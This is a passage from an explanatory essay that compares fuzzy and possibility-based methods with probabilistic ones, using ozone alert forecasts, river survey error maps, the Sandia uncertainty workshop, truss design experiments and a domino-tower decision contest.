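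The missing snow also shows that the ignorance number can be low when the inputs are wrong, because it measures how well the inputs fit the rules. With the curves that Lawson and Lyman published in 2024, an input of no snow activates the rule for background ozone to a degree of about 0.99. Background ozone then has a possibility of about 0.99, and the ignorance is about 0.01. If the snow was missing from all 31 weather scenarios, they would have agreed with one another too, so a percentage based on counting them would have been just as misleading.

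Version 1.0 corrects the forecast snow depth toward the observed depth. Utah State University also plans to install cheap snow sensors and to read snow cover from existing webcams. The developers found the faults quickly, which is evidence that the system is easy to maintain. It is weaker evidence for fuzzy rules in particular, because both faults were in the inputs and would have been just as easy to find in a regression that used the same four numbers.

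Lawson writes that Clyfar is performing better than the Center's past efforts, partly because it communicates risk, but gives no figures. Clearer communication could make forecasts more useful without making them more accurate. A fair comparison would run Clyfar and the earlier methods on the same days, using the weather forecasts available at the time.

The Center planned to run version 1.0 every six hours from December 2025 and to publish the results after the season. Lyman and colleagues report that the alert program was "successfully implemented" in the winter of 2025–26, but this shows only that the service ran, not how accurate it was. In July 2026, Lawson reported that a paper in preparation would use the new scorecard to learn from that winter's mistakes. Lawson acknowledges that the scorecard ignores the order of the categories, which is a weakness for ozone forecasts. If extreme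 ozone occurs, a forecast that put all its support on "elevated" scores the same as one that put it all on "background", although the first would have prepared an operator far better.

The Center has begun rerunning one fixed version of Clyfar on old weather forecasts. These reforecasts could provide more cases without the system changing during the test. Winters with many high-ozone days, like 2022–23, would be much more informative than 2024–25, but they would count as a test only if the builders hadn't used them to draw the curves.

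If the alerts work, even a long record will be hard to interpret. The alerts are meant to get companies to reduce emissions when ozone threatens, and 42% of the 192 subscribers come from the energy industry. If Clyfar indicates elevated ozone, operators postpone their work, and the reading stops at 65 ppb, the forecast will look too high because people acted on it. The Center would have to ask what operators did after each alert to find out whether the service is useful, and allow for the effect of those actions on ozone to find out whether the possibilities are right.

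### Estimating errors in river maps

Fuzzy rules are also in regular use for measuring how much gravel a river has moved, a field where true values are much easier to obtain. Researchers survey the same stretch twice, make an elevation map from each survey, and subtract one map from the other. Some of the apparent change is survey error, which is usually larger on a steep bank with few measured points than on a flat gravel bar with many. The simplest correction ignores this difference and assumes the same error everywhere.

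In 2010, Joseph Wheaton and colleagues wrote this knowledge as fuzzy rules. Their system takes the slope and the density of survey points in each cell of the map, applies rules such as "if the slope is steep and the points are sparse, the error is high", and defuzzifies the result into a single error value for that cell. They tried it on five years of surveys of a stretch of the River Feshie in Scotland.

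The next step turns the output into a probability statement. If the errors in the two maps are δ₁ and δ₂, the usual calculation counts an elevation change as real at 95% confidence if it is larger than

1.96 · √(δ₁² + δ₂²)

Suppose the rules give an error of 4 cm on a gravel bar and 12 cm on a bank, in both surveys. The thresholds are then 11 cm and 33 cm, so a drop of 20 cm counts as erosion on the bar but not on the bank. If the rules gave the bar twice the error, its threshold would be 22 cm and the same drop would not count in the river's gravel budget.

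This calculation treats the fuzzy output as a standard deviation, which gives it a checkable meaning that Clyfar's activations lack. But nothing in the rules makes the output a standard deviation. Its size depends on where the builder places the curves for "low" and "high" error, so the 95% is right only if those curves are right.

Sara Bangen and colleagues compared three versions of such a system, each with a different number of inputs, at 34 river sites in 2016 and judged that all three gave plausible estimates. An estimate is plausible if it has a reasonable size and is larger where surveyors expect larger errors. A gross mistake would fail this test. But the rules already contain the surveyors' expectations, so an output that matches them mainly shows that the program applies the rules as intended. Plausibility is also not enough to decide which version is right, because errors of 6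 cm and 10 cm for the same cell may both look reasonable even though at most one can be the standard deviation.

Mapping a road or rock outcrop that hasn't moved twice is a stricter test, because the true change is zero. If the estimated errors are right, about 5% of the cells should show a change above the 95% threshold. If 20% do, and the errors follow a bell curve, the real errors are about 1.5 times as large as estimated. If hardly any do, the estimated errors are too large and the method is discarding real erosion elsewhere.

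However, roads and outcrops are firm, dry and easy to survey, so they mostly test the rules for small errors. The rules for steep or submerged ground matter more, but the surface there may have changed between surveys. Surveyors can test these rules by leaving some of their measured points out of the map and then comparing the map with those points. An afternoon's work can produce hundreds of comparisons, although neighboring points share errors and so aren't fully independent. Fuzzy rules in river surveys therefore mostly save surveyors the effort of collecting data they could get. Anyone with enough comparisons could also fit an ordinary statistical model of the error and check whether the rules do any better.

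### The Sandia challenge problems

Neither the ozone forecasts nor the river maps directly compare fuzzy and probabilistic methods. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to compare theories of uncertainty by giving their supporters the same problems. It held a workshop in Albuquerque in August 2002, and the journal *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* published a special issue on it in 2004.

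One group of problems asked about the quantity

*y* = (*a* + *b*)ᵃ

when experts supply only ranges for *a* and *b*. In the simplest case, *a* lies between 0.1 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 1. It follows that *y* lies between 0.69 and 2. Anyone who uses only the ranges can say no more about the chance that *y* exceeds 1.5 than that it is between 0 and 1. Someone who assumes that *a* and *b* are independent and evenly spread over their ranges gets a chance of about 8%. Both calculations are correct. The 8% comes from the added assumptions, and because *a* and *b* were made-up quantities with no true values, no later measurement could show whether those assumptions were good.

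The participants disagreed about whether the problems were fair. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argued that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty and that the problems didn't resemble what experts can realistically be asked. They still solved some of the problems. When an expert gives a range of 0 to 1, a statistician would normally ask more questions, but the workshop's rules didn't allow this. *Solving black box computation problems using expert knowledge theory and methods* (2004) also covers both how analysts obtain experts' knowledge and how they calculate with it.

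Scott Ferson and other participants summed up the workshop in the special issue, reporting wide disagreement about methods and foundations but substantial agreement about the answers. Most participants thought that lack of knowledge raises issues of its own, while some maintained that probability could handle all of it. Sandia's web page for the *Epistemic Uncertainty Project* says only that the workshop helped people understand one another's viewpoints. Agreement about answers is useful to an engineer who worries that the choice of theory will change every result, but it can't show which theory leads to better decisions. That requires comparing decisions with their outcomes.

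### Trusses built from competing designs

Engineers at Virginia Tech had already made such a comparison in the 1990s. George Maglaras's dissertation, *Experimental comparison of probabilistic methods and fuzzy sets for designing under uncertainty*, describes a truss (a framework of bars) fixed at one end and fitted with dampers to reduce vibration. A design failed if certain points on the truss shook too hard. The dampers' properties varied, and the designer could choose where to add masses.

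Maglaras described the dampers with probability distributions in one analysis and with fuzzy numbers in the other. A search program then found the positions with the lowest probability of failure and those with the lowest possibility of failure. Maglaras did this for two problems, built each resulting design 29 times and counted the failures. The probabilistic designs failed significantly less often.

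The reason is how the two methods combine the different ways a structure can fail. Suppose a truss can fail in two independent ways, and a designer has two options.

| Design | First way of failing | Second way of failing | Whole truss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Possibility 0.5, probability 10% | Possibility 0.5, probability 10% | Possibility 0.5, probability 19% |
| B | Possibility 0.6, probability 12% | Possibility 0.2, probability 2% | Possibility 0.6, probability 14% |

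The possibility of failure is the larger of the two possibilities, so a designer who minimizes it chooses design A, which fails more often. Design B has a slightly higher risk of one failure but almost no risk of the other. Maglaras found the same pattern in the real designs. The fuzzy method tended to equalize the possibilities of all the failures, while the probabilistic method mainly reduced the failures that were easiest to prevent.

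The experiment doesn't show how large the difference usually is, because Maglaras chose problems in which the two designs would have very different failure rates. Testing designs with closer failure rates would have been impractical, since reliably distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 builds of each design, or 400 trusses in all. The dampers' variation was also known well enough to describe with probability distributions, which is when probability should do best.

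Chen's later dissertation, *Comparing Probabilistic and Fuzzy Set Approaches for Designing* (2000), varied the amount of information. Its two design problems, one with dampers and one with stacks of dominoes, were meant to expose the weaknesses of probabilistic methods when little is known. In both, failure occurs only in a narrow range of the uncertain values. Chen found that probabilistic methods are better when there is enough information, but possibility-based methods can be better when there is little.

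A guessed probability distribution can badly understate the risk when only a narrow range of values causes failure. Suppose a machine shakes itself apart if its natural frequency is between 98 and 100 hertz, and the designer knows only that the frequency is between 90 and 110. Treating all frequencies in that range as equally likely gives a 10% chance of failure. A cautious designer might widen the range to 80–120 hertz, but this lowers the calculated chance to 5%. If most machines are near 99 hertz, both figures are far too low. The possibility of failure is 1 with either range, so a designer who relies on it will keep changing the machine until the dangerous frequencies fall outside the range the machine could have.

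*Comparison of Probabilistic and Possibility Theory-Based Methods for Design Against Catastrophic Failure* gives much the same explanation, that with little information the most cautious possibility distribution is easier to find than the most cautious probability distribution. The possibility distribution with the widest range is always the most cautious, while the most cautious probability distribution depends on where the danger lies. The paper also finds that possibility-based methods are less cautious than probabilistic ones when a system can fail in many ways, and tend to be more cautious when several things have to go wrong together.

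Possibility-based designs are not always the safer choice. A review, *Possibility and evidence theory‐based design optimization*, concludes that they are more conservative and may suit protection against catastrophic failure. That can hold where a designer can add strength until the possibility of failure is low enough. In Maglaras's work, the designers could only move masses around, and the possibility-based designs were less reliable.

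Chen recommended combining the methods when information is scarce, and engineers have continued in this direction. *Theory and application of possibility and evidence in reliability analysis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews design methods that deal with both randomness and lack of knowledge and use statistical distributions for the randomness.

### Domino towers and scarce data

Testing hundreds of decisions is much cheaper if the outcomes already exist. Haftka, Rosca and Nikolaidis (2004), in *Using data bases to test methods for decisions under uncertainty*, used the heights of domino towers that people had stacked until they fell. Rosca had built 50 of the towers, and 16 competitors had built 90.

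In a game built from the records, Rosca promises a height and wins if she reaches it and her competitor doesn't beat it by more than a fixed handicap. A higher promise is harder for her to reach but also harder for her competitor to beat. With a handicap of 5 and a promise of 32 blocks, she reaches 32 about 60% of the time, and competitors stay at 37 or below 72% of the time. She therefore wins about 0.60 × 0.72 = 43% of all pairings.

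Haftka and colleagues gave each method only ten tower heights from which to choose the promise, five of Rosca's and five of her competitors', drawn at random. The probabilistic method fitted a normal or gamma distribution to each set and maximized the probability of winning. The possibilistic method drew a triangle from the lowest height to the highest, with its peak at the average, then balanced the possibility that Rosca would fall short against the possibility that the competitor would beat her. The researchers repeated this for 80 samples and five handicaps, making 400 decisions, and checked each against all 4,500 pairings of towers. In a further run, they deliberately widened all the distributions, as engineers often do when data are scarce.

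| Average share of games won | Probability, gamma | Probability, normal | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All towers known | 52.9% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Five towers from each side | 49.5% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Five towers, widened distributions | 47.4% | 49.5% | 49.1% |

Haftka and colleagues had expected possibility to do better relative to probability when data were scarce, but it didn't. The differences in the second row are small compared with the variation between samples, which was about 5 percentage points at each handicap. In the third row, the two probabilistic methods differ more from each other than the better one differs from possibility. A builder with five data points might therefore gain more from choosing the right curve than from choosing correctly between probability and possibility.

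The contest also penalized poor choices very little. With a handicap of 5, every promise from 28 to 33 blocks wins between 39% and 43% of the games. The contest favored the probabilistic method as well. Haftka and colleagues scored the methods by the share of games won, which only the probabilistic method was designed to maximize. They also let it use curves already known to fit domino towers, though someone with only five records wouldn't know which curve to use.

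The methods gave very different results in one constructed case, where Rosca's own height is almost certain and the competitor's is very uncertain. With the probabilistic method, Rosca promises about 30 blocks, which she nearly always reaches, and wins 50% of the time. With the possibilistic method, she promises 33, close to her average, so she falls short about half the time and wins only 26%. When the competitor is so unpredictable, promising a few more blocks hardly changes the chance of being beaten, so it makes sense for Rosca to promise a height she can reliably reach. The possibilistic method instead gives a danger more weight the less anyone knows about it. This is an unwelcome result for a theory that people recommend for cases of ignorance, though it comes from this particular decision rule and depends on which player's average is higher.

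The same experiment shows that good decisions can come with poor uncertainty figures. One sample of five competitors' towers had heights of 27, 37, 37, 27 and 31, so the triangle ran from 27 to 37 and gave every height outside that range a possibility of 0. In the full record, 27 of the 90 towers (30%) were outside the range, so the triangle clearly fails the validity test. A share this large is to be expected, because a sixth value drawn from the same source has about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

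The first triangle ruled out almost a third of the actual outcomes. The widened triangle was three times as wide, running from about 17 to 47 blocks, and left out only one tower in 90. Yet the possibilistic method won 49.1% of its games with either triangle, because widening both players' triangles by the same factor leaves the balance between them unchanged, and Rosca promises the same height. She therefore couldn't have learned from her results that the first triangle was too narrow.

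In an earlier contest, recounted by Haftka and colleagues, Peter Walley asked 17 people to bet on games in the 1982 soccer World Cup. Those who used upper and lower probabilities did better than the one who used ordinary Bayesian probabilities, but with only one Bayesian, the difference may be due to the person rather than the method. Participants who gave win, draw and loss similar probabilities also did better than those who gave very different ones, a result that both Walley's critics and his supporters could cite in their favor. Haftka and colleagues suggest that these participants may have done well because they knew how little they knew about soccer.

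None of these contests tested rules written by experts, because the domino triangles came from measured heights and the bettors gave their judgments directly. A more direct test would give gas operators a forecaster's rules and the same forecaster's probabilities for several winters, and record the operators' costs as well as ozone levels.
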